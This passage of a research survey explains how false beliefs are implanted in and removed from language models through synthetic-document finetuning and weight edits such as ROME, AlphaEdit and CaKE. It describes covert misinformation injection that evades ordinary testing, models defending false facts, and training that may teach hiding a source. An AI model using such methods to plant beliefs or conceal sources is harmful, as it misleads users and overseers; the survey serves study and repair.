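Next, a model criticises and rewrites each draft. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision substantially increased belief, but later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency with the context and direct statement of the claim mattered much more than realism.

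Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the training objective, so the model learns to expect such documents after the tag rather than everywhere. They also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The finished models still mention the topic somewhat more often than the original does, and SDF can leave traces in the activations on unrelated text.

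The last step is finetuning. In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Variety among the training documents mainly affected the depth of belief. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, the training text consisted of paraphrases of the universe context. As variety increased, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the claim much more in indirect reasoning. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learned to recite facts from ten paraphrases but struggled to combine the facts. A rumour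 about bracelets that always appears in the same few sentences may therefore produce a shallower belief than one taken for granted in news stories, shopping guides and medical forums.

The models learned a claim about equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. They usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims took the most documents.

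Warnings also had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and false, and in one version added a note identifying which parts were false. The labels weakened belief only in the most blatant falsehoods. When asked, the models could recognise from the label that a document was untrustworthy, yet they still learned from it. The researchers prevented belief across all the claims only when they trained the models on conversations that each included an instruction to pretend the claim was true, and then removed the instruction for testing. This suggests that, when cleaning a corpus, removing a post about bracelets works better than putting a "misinformation" label above it.

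### Prompting, weight editing and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility, one fact at a time.

| Class | Example of a false fact | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
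| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

At least two of the paper's 24 facts, the ones about concrete and Fibonacci ratios, are causal. The paper groups its results by plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the results differ for causal claims.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that argued for the false fact as convincingly as possible, then used the best one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which writes new associations directly into selected weight matrices. AlphaEdit works on single-sentence facts, so they split each universe context into many short statements and edited those into the model.

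#### Generality

Three tests measured how broadly a model applied a false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first used downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second used questions about causal implications, which covered a direct consequence of the fact without stating it, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third used Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from several assumptions, to test less direct consequences. One task was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

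Both prompting and SDF made the models use the false facts in all three tests, though less reliably for egregious facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, partly because statements short enough for it often lost the context that connected them to the others, and longer ones made the edits noisy. Making more edits per statement didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit's failure here is therefore weaker evidence about editing a single simple fact.

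The Fibonacci example shows how a false causal claim can affect a model's advice. Slocum and colleagues asked models whether a university should add psychology and neuroscience to its master's degree in finance. The SDF model recommended doing so and cited the invented brain scans as evidence. The prompted model gave almost the same answer. The AlphaEdit model discussed both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci ratios.

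A language model classified each answer as fitting the true or the false version. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so the reported rates leave out cases in which the tested model did not commit to either version. The unmodified model already favoured many of the false versions of events after the cutoff, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. High scores for those events are therefore weaker evidence of SDF's effect than the scores for subtle facts.

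#### Robustness

Prompted models and SDF models responded very differently when challenged. In one test, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it had to find the error in a text that supported the false fact. In a third, a second language model argued against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often returned to the truth. The SDF models mostly kept the false fact unless it was egregious, and some tried to persuade the opposing model that it was true.

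For example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion in August 2022. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed after being told that it had been finetuned on something false. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers used SDF to implant six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and told it to think critically about possible contradictions. Belief stayed about the same up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. It switched between the false fact and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A model that deeply believes the bracelet claim is therefore unlikely to correct itself just because a user asks it to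 think harder, although future training could teach models to question what they know.

Outside evidence was more effective. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true version, belief in the false fact fell substantially. But a search that returned the false version moved the unmodified model, which originally had the fact right, toward the false version by a similar amount, so the models were mostly following whatever the search returned. A health assistant that looks up bracelets might therefore give good advice while the false association stays in its weights.

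#### Internal representation

Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. They counted an implanted fact as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts outside the egregious class passed this test, whether implanted by prompting or by SDF. Since the prompted models often abandoned the same facts under pressure, passing an ordinary truth probe is not good evidence of deep belief.

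They also built a stricter test, called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. A false fact passes the test only if a probe trained on the other topics fails to detect that it is false. With SDF, all the false events after the cutoff passed, as did three of the five before it. The probes detected most of the other false facts.

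If a probe detects an implanted false fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. One of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that. The implanted true facts guard against a probe that merely recognises synthetic text, but the documents about false facts could still differ in tone from those about true ones.

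### Why blatant falsehoods stay brittle

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance the pull is a quarter as strong. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which would make the pull an eighth as strong. The model then used the false law when given a physics problem, but chose the correct law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely to be true.

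Slocum and colleagues saw the same split in Llama 3.3 70B, which believed the claim by the tests of generality but not by some of the tests of robustness. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model recognised the error.

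A likely explanation is that the old knowledge survives and the prompt determines which version the model uses. The true law is connected to much else that a model learns about orbits, tides and spacecraft, and documents about one false claim can't replace all of it. An ordinary physics problem gives the model little reason to compare the two laws, but a request for criticism prompts the comparison, and the model then favors the true law. The experiments don't test this mechanism directly, but the role of prior knowledge is well supported. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This predicted how well SDF would later work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

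Models also needed more varied text to believe egregious facts. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, keeping the total amount of training the same, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50% on open questions. Belief in more plausible facts fell only slightly.

By this reasoning, "copper bracelets cause migraines" could become quite deeply embedded in a model. The claim sounds odd, but it conflicts with far less of what the model has learned than "smoking prevents lung cancer" does. The smoking claim would probably be easier to expose, because the model still retains the truth and a critical question can bring it out. A test suite containing only blatant falsehoods would therefore make repairs look easier than they are.

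### Effects on other beliefs

Training on one false claim can also change how a model represents unrelated statements. One researcher tested this with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and three blatant falsehoods from Wang and colleagues: bad advice on baking cakes, a dwarf planet that nobody has discovered, and arithmetic whose answers depend on location. The test used 40 simple statements, for example that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*.

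A probe gave each statement a probability of being true. Its direction w was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in a separate set of translations:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The separation is the average probability for the true statements minus the average for the false ones, so 1 would be perfect.

| Text used to finetune the 8-billion-parameter model | Separation |
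|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking advice (40,000 documents) | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet (60,000 documents) | 0.73 |
| False arithmetic (80,000 documents) | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.75 |

Finetuning on each of the three false claims made true and false statements harder to separate, even when the researcher trained a new probe afterward. In the 3-billion-parameter model, separation fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. The neutral dialogues and truthful conversations had no such effect.

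The mathematics text presumably contained few falsehoods, yet training on it lowered separation by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.15 for the false claims. Much of the drop for the false claims could therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text. The false claims with more documents also had larger effects, so the amount of training may matter too. None of the controls trained the model on an equal number of synthetic documents that stated the truth about the same subjects, which would show whether the falsehoods themselves lowered separation.

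In the same experiment, training on the baking advice generalized to related statements only in the smaller model. The probability of the advice itself rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47, still below even odds, in the larger one. The probability of related statements that should also have become more likely rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one.

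Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a related side effect when they asked models whether things were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and an Ondari River, an average probability of 0.008 of being real. Across 25 models, each trained by SDF on a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343. Confidence in real things stayed about the same, so the models had mainly become more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. Removing the implanted fact might not undo this, and a test about that fact alone wouldn't detect it.

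### False facts supplied in the prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from medicine to video games, and wrote documents for each. In training, they put each document after a tag containing its fact. They left the tag out of the training objective, so the model learned to write as though the tagged fact were true. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

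The next test used false facts that the model had never trained on. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Each fact came with 100 documents, so the amount of training grew with the number of facts. In a smaller test with 40 training facts, however, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised belief only from 28% to 32%, which suggests that the number of different facts matters more.

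The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, belief rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it was mostly following the tag, since it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

Under pressure, the Qwen3-8B model kept asserting a false fact less often than models trained on that specific fact by ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger asked it about the fact, then told it twice that reliable sources said the opposite. It still asserted the fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, raised the figure to 55%. That reward could also have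 taught the model to hide where it got the fact, without making it believe the fact any more deeply.

The activations suggested deeper belief than the conversations did. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained one. For true facts, the trained model's average was 0.010. However, the count didn't predict which facts the trained model would defend and which it would abandon.

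One reason may be that training had weakened the signal in general. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Deleting a false fact from the prompt does not change the weights that made the model less likely to register falsehoods.

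## Overwriting a claim by editing weights

One way to correct a false claim in a model's weights is to find the weights that matter most for that claim and change only those. The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), by Meng and colleagues. Researchers have tested ROME and its successors mostly on facts about people and places, so it is largely an inference that they would work on causal claims. The closest experiments concern common-sense judgements such as whether sunglasses block the sun.

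### Choosing a place to edit

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of the correct object in the normal run, the run with a noisy subject and the noisy run with one clean vector restored, then

total effect = P₁ − P₂

indirect effect = P₃ − P₂

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct object, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one vector raises it again. For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised that average by 8.7 percentage points.

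To separate the contributions of attention and MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at their noisy values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they help the model recall a fact mainly by feeding the MLPs above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have this effect. They propose that middle-layer MLPs take the subject as input and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

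Restoring the MLP output of one layer usually had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time to get their results for MLPs. The model seems to build up a fact over several layers, which fits badly with editing only one.

### The rank-one edit

An MLP has two matrices. The first turns a token's vector into a list of coefficients, and the second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues call the whole list of coefficients a key, k, and the output a value, v = Wk. (In Geva and colleagues' picture, by contrast, each coefficient belongs to a separate memory with its own key and value.)

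The derivation assumes that training has fitted W to a large set of pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, so that W minimises the total squared error Σᵢ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means turning a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C measures how large ordinary keys tend to be along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

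The editor now wants a new matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but gives exactly the output v* for the key k*. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, adds one term with an unknown column vector Λ:

W′C = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The requirement W′k* = v* then determines Λ, and the result is

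W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the gap between the new output and the old one. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines which other keys receive part of the change, and its factor C⁻¹ makes the update smaller along directions that are common in ordinary text. The denominator scales the update so that the output for k* changes by exactly the gap. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one. This gives the method its name, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that it can also reveal which layer was edited.

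To edit the bracelet claim, the editor first runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "copper bracelets" and averages the keys at the last token to get k*. A numerical search then finds v*, an output vector that makes the model complete "copper bracelets cause" with the chosen new object. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "copper bracelets are a", so that the model still treats copper bracelets as bracelets. The editor changes W only after this search.

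An editor who only wants to delete the link to migraines must still supply another effect as the new object, perhaps "stains", since copper can turn skin green.

ROME worked well when Meng and colleagues used it to write false facts into GPT-2 XL. The new object became more probable than the old one for all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. Finetuning GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, with a limit on the size of the weight changes, also made it describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a biologist. The same edit with ROME did not change Millikan's field. However, fifteen volunteers who compared texts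 from edited models found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many at once, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, and no longer requires W′k* = v* to hold exactly. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, write the objective for such edits as the sum of two squared errors, one over the facts to keep and one over the facts to change. The new matrix is therefore a compromise between preserving the first set and changing the second.

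AlphaEdit protects old knowledge more strictly, by projecting the update onto directions that have no effect on a chosen set of keys. (This protects what the model already knew, but it doesn't make the new claim easier to use, and AlphaEdit's claims were shallow in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth.)

### How an edit leaks

An example with two-number keys shows both the leak and the drawback of stopping it. Let C be the identity matrix I, so ordinary keys use both directions equally. Let the key for copper bracelets be k* = (1, 0) and the key for a neighbouring subject, say copper rings, be (0.6, 0.8). Let d be the gap v* − Wk*.

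With C = I, the formula adds the matrix d(1, 0) to W. The output for bracelets changes by d, as intended. The output for rings also changes, by (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)d = 0.6d, even though the edit wasn't meant to affect rings.

The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the key for rings, so an update along it has no effect on rings. The key for bracelets has a component of only 0.8 in that direction, so the editor has to divide by 0.8 to get the full effect, which makes the update d(1, −0.75). The change for rings is now (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8)d = 0. The row (1, −0.75) has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, so the update is 1.25 times as large as before.

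The first update did not affect a third subject with the key (0, 1), but the larger update adds −0.75d to its output. The required update also grows quickly as the neighbour's key gets more similar to the edited subject's. If the neighbour's key were (0.96, 0.28), the update would need to be about 3.6 times as large as the first. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to change one key's output without affecting others, but it also has far more keys to protect.

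ROME's matrix C provides a weaker version of this protection. Adding the key for rings, n = (0.6, 0.8), to C once gives C = I + nnᵀ and reduces the leak from 60% to 37%. Adding it nine times reduces the leak to 9%.

A leak isn't always an error. "Copper bangles" should receive the change because it means nearly the same thing. Rings should receive it too if the reason for the correction is that copper worn on the skin has no effect on headaches, but not if the editor knows only about bracelets. The angle between two keys doesn't determine which case applies, so the editor has to decide which neighbours an edit should reach.

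### Changing the relation

ROME replaces the object of a triple, but a causal correction may need to change the relation and keep the object. For example, if people with migraines buy copper bracelets as a remedy, the model should stop completing "copper bracelets cause" with "migraines" but should still complete "people buy copper bracelets to treat" with "migraines".

An edit at the subject's last token is poorly suited to this. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model's representation of "bracelets" can't depend on whether the next word is "cause" or "contain". *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) gives this as the reason ROME edits also change the model's answers about other facts involving the same subject. After an edit that made the model call the German footballer Marco Reus a British citizen, it also gave British answers about his wife and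 other relationships.

They therefore moved the edit to the last token of the relation, where the model has already processed both subject and relation, and to a later layer (the 36th of 48 in GPT-2 XL). Different subjects have similar keys there, so they added a sample of other subjects' keys to C. This is the soft protection from the example above. They tested the edits on 10,000 facts.

| Test on GPT-2 XL | ROME | Edit at the relation |
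|---|---|---|
| New object preferred on the edited prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New object preferred on paraphrases | 96.4% | 71.5% |
| Other subjects keep their answers | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| The same subject's other facts survive | 41.1% | 78.5% |

Far more of the subject's other facts stayed intact, but results were worse for paraphrases, other subjects and fluency. Without the added keys, only 35.1% of the answers for other subjects stayed the same. The pattern was similar in GPT-J and Llama 2. The last row of the table matters a lot for a causal claim, because a repair that turned "migraines" into "stains" in every sentence about bracelets would erase the true statement that people buy them for headaches. Liu and colleagues still changed only the object, so they did not test whether a model can learn a different relation between the same two things.

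Wei and colleagues found that editing relations and editing entities (subjects and objects) are not interchangeable. When they used ROME to edit relations in GPT-2 XL, the model scored 99.99% on tests of the relation but only 27.92% on tests of the entities in the same facts. Edits to entities scored 99.93% on entity tests and 96.12% on relation tests, although the relation score fell to 74.46% on rephrased prompts. The researchers explain little about how they posed a relation edit, so it is hard to say exactly what the model had learned. Still, the result suggests that one kind of question is not enough to check a causal repair.

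Researchers also disagree about where to edit a relation. Wei and colleagues traced 1,207 facts by adding noise to the relation's tokens and found strong effects in attention layers as well as in higher MLPs. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) places relations in the fifth MLP layer, well below the layers that Liu and colleagues edited. In Liu and colleagues' traces, almost all of the effect came from the relation's last token. This token was also the last one in the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so one would expect a strong effect there whatever the model stores.

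### General claims and true-or-false judgements

A causal prompt such as "copper bracelets cause" has several right endings, unlike "The Space Needle is in", which has one. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by editing judgements instead of endings, using models that labelled statements such as "soil absorbs oil" or "furnishings make noise" true or false. The same approach could delete a causal link by changing the label of "copper bracelets cause migraines" from true to false, so the editor wouldn't have to invent another effect.

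The experiments used GPT-2 Large and XL. Before finetuning, GPT-2 XL was correct about 51% of the time, close to chance, and causal tracing found no clear pattern. After finetuning on the task, it was correct about 77% of the time on one of the two datasets, and the traces became distinct. Tracing a causal claim is therefore likely to be informative only if the model already gives the claim reliably.

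The researchers then corrected the remaining errors with an adapted form of MEMIT, editing at the last token of the subject, the verb or the object. They compared this with finetuning on the same errors. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL on a dataset about physical plausibility. The third column counts judgements about related statements that should have stayed the same, such as "rocks absorb oil" after a correction about soil.

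| Method | Errors corrected | Other judgements unchanged | Supporting reasons judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Edit at the subject | 72.1% | 72.7% | 35.9% |
| Edit at the verb | 87.9% | 58.2% | 31.1% |
| Edit at the object | 75.5% | 58.0% | 34.7% |
| Finetuning, stopped early | 39.6% | 77.1% | 55.7% |
| Finetuning, fixed length | 99.6% | 25.9% | 62.3% |

Of the three edits, editing the verb corrected the most errors, but it also changed about 42% of the judgements that should have stayed the same. In a causal claim, the equivalent edit would be at the word "cause". Every causal claim contains that word or something like it, so its key is probably similar across many claims, and editing it could change the model's judgements of many other claims. On the second dataset, the object was the best token to edit and the verb the worst, so the results give no general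 rule for which token to edit in a causal claim.

The last column covers statements that support the corrected judgement, such as "soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". The edits had little effect on this metric, although the abstract reports that they perform well across the metrics. On the second dataset the rate was 39.4% before editing and between 37.8% and 41.9% after. A model could correct a claim without learning these statements, because they are reasons for the judgement rather than consequences of it. Even so, a model that labels the bracelet claim false but still treats the explanation behind it as true (that copper passes through the skin, say) could easily infer the claim again.

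True-or-false labels and triples both leave out the size of the risk. Correcting the general claim should also change the model's prediction about Anna's bracelet on a particular morning, but Gupta and colleagues did not test individual cases like this.

### Changing the consequences

A causal claim is mostly useful as a step in further reasoning. For example, when a user mentions headaches, the model recalls possible causes and then gives advice. An edited model often fails at this kind of multi-step reasoning even when it answers direct questions correctly. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the reason.

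The researchers studied questions with two steps, or hops, such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Early layers work out the country at the second "of". Middle layers carry it to the last token, "is", and later layers find its capital. To check this account, they replaced the representation of the country at the last token with that of another country. The answer changed to match the new country in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B.

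ROME and MEMIT edit early layers, and their edits take effect only when the edited subject passes through those layers. In a two-hop question, this works if the edited fact is the first hop. If it is the second, the subject appears only after the edited layers, so the model uses the old fact. Methods that edit late layers fail when the edited fact is the first hop, because the model has completed that hop before it reaches the edited layers.

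The model would often need the bracelet claim as the second step of an inference. If a prompt mentions only "the thing Anna wears on her wrist", the model first has to identify this as a copper bracelet. That may happen after the edited layer, where the old association with migraines would still be in place.

The edited model answered direct questions much more accurately than indirect ones. On a benchmark of chained facts, Llama 3 8B answered 86.8% of the individual steps correctly after ROME edits but only 17.6% of the full questions. It scored 76.3% and 11.5% after MEMIT edits, and 66.1% and 10.1% after AlphaEdit edits.

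Yao and colleagues' own method, circuit-aware knowledge editing (CaKE), trains the model on tasks that require it to use the new fact at different depths. Suppose the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan. In one kind of task, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6, and the model must give the page on which the person's country appears. The tasks resemble Zhang and colleagues' colour passages and probably help for the same reason.

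In the 8-billion-parameter model, CaKE answered 90.6% of the steps and 57.3% of the full questions, while plain LoRA finetuning on the same facts answered 27.6% of the full questions. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the full-question scores were closer, at 65.4% for CaKE and 53.2% for plain finetuning, so larger models may benefit less from CaKE. CaKE trains LoRA corrections in every layer, so it is not a local edit that changes only the few weights holding a claim.

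Yao and colleagues note that such questions are easier when the model writes out its reasoning, because each step becomes a direct question. Models that reason at length before answering should benefit, but they also have more chances to contradict the edit.

### What "causal editing" means

In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted edited models to think step by step and counted how often they refuted themselves. A response counted as a self-refutation if the model stated the new fact, explicitly denied it and ended with another answer. One edited model said that cricket began in Australia and then explained that it had actually begun in England. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 30% of initially successful AlphaEdit edits ended in self-refutation. Some prompts offered both answers and asked the model to describe the subject first, which makes it more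 likely to return to the original answer.

Their remedy, published in May 2026, is "causal editing", where "causal" refers to a story about why a fact changed. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the story might be that the tower was dismantled and rebuilt there because of a diplomatic agreement. The edited facts are ordinary ones, such as where a sport began or who leads a government, rather than claims about causes.

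The case for adding a story rests partly on a test of an unedited Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers forced the model's reply to begin with the false answer and let it continue. The model went on to refute that answer in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included an explanatory story. They conclude that inserting an isolated fact is flawed in principle. But the unedited model still had all its knowledge of the truth, so it was sensible for it to correct a falsehood it had been forced to state. The fall to 6.6% is better evidence that a model accepts a change more readily when the prompt explains it.

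The training method, called CODE, moves the effect of the story from the prompt into the weights. One copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the question q and the story N. Another copy, the student, sees only the question. The student first trains on the teacher's best answers. It then writes its own answers y, and training adjusts its weights to minimise

Σₜ KL( P_teacher(· | q, N, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_student(· | q, y₍<t₎) )

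The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At each position t, the sum compares the two models' predictions for the next token, given the student's answer so far. Training on the student's own text, called on-policy self-distillation, teaches it to stay consistent in the kind of answer it writes.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.0% of two-hop questions correctly after CODE and 14.0% after AlphaEdit. Its self-refutation rate was 6.5% after CODE and 29.4% after AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5 7B, CaKE led to higher accuracy than CODE with similarly expanded training data (87.8% against 77.3%) but far more self-refutation (28.6% against 2.2%). Yao and colleagues found that CaKE caused almost no loss of general ability, but Li and colleagues saw Qwen's score on a broad knowledge test fall from 71.95% to 39.40% after 90 simultaneous CaKE edits.

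Removing the story lowered CODE's accuracy on Llama from 67.0% to 14.8%. On Qwen, accuracy fell less, to 62.0%, but self-refutation rose from 5.8% to 54.4%.

For a false causal claim, the equivalent story would explain why people believed the claim and what is wrong with it. In the bracelet case, it could describe the shop with the flickering lights. The explanation would have to be true, because the model learns it along with the correction. When Li and colleagues asked edited models "Why?", the models gave the intended reason, which a language model had invented, in 66% to 87% of successful edits. The researchers point out that real documents can replace the invented story. Such documents exist for many debunked claims.

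Repairs may also go better than these experiments suggest. Most editing tests replace a true claim with a false one, which conflicts with related facts the model has learned. A repair does the opposite, so those facts should support the new claim, unless the model learned the false claim along with a whole system of claims that support it.

### Whether tracing finds the right layer

The case for editing a particular layer assumes that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly, edited each with ROME at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better in layers where that fact's tracing effect was strong. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of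 the largest possible increase.

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the tracing effect correlated weakly with edit success, and in the wrong direction (−0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 changed them successfully.

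One reason to be careful with this result is that ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the researchers got similar results with other editing methods and with other measures of success, including tests on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

They also tried tasks closer to tracing. The one most relevant to removal was erasure, in which they lowered the probability of the stored answer without writing in a new one. Knowing where a fact is stored hardly helped with erasure, although that is where it should help most. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It did best when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing and has little practical use.

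Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. Since each layer adds to a running total, a large enough change in one layer can override the others. They acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. Layers depend on the output of earlier ones, and reordering them usually damages a model badly, so it is odd that a fact can be inserted at so many layers.

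Defenders of localisation can reply that Meng and colleagues had already compared edits at different layers and tokens. On average, the most successful edits were at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the same place that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify that token, but they object that an average over many facts doesn't help to choose a layer for a particular one. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a toy model with two layers, and there too the first MLP had the larger effect, but this result is also an average.

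Gupta and colleagues traced their models again after editing and found a stronger effect at the edited token. The effect peaked at 0.468 at the verb, compared with 0.200 after finetuning. They take this as support for the link between tracing and editing, but it could equally mean that the edit created a concentrated store that wasn't there before.

The best reply to Hase and colleagues comes from work on chained questions. They measured success on short prompts that tested direct recall of the fact, and an edit to almost any layer may be enough to pass such a test. Yao and colleagues found that the layer matters when the model has to use the fact, because an edit to an early layer misses the second hop and an edit to a late layer misses the first. Tracing how a model uses a claim may therefore be more informative than tracing how it recalls one, although Yao and colleagues solved the problem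 by training all the layers rather than picking a better one.

The practical way to correct the bracelet claim is to try editing several layers and compare the results on indirect questions. Gupta and colleagues did part of this when they chose layers and tokens using one set of statements and tested them on another. If Hase and colleagues are right that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, a successful edit may leave the old claim in the layers that held it. The model would then answer correctly because a newer signal outweighs the old one, and a prompt that fails to trigger the edit could make it repeat the old claim about migraines.

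## Detecting, tracing and reversing an injected claim

The tools that correct a false claim can also plant one, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the planted claim. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers injected incorrect biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to inject misinformation into Llama 3 8B. The model's average score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems didn't change.

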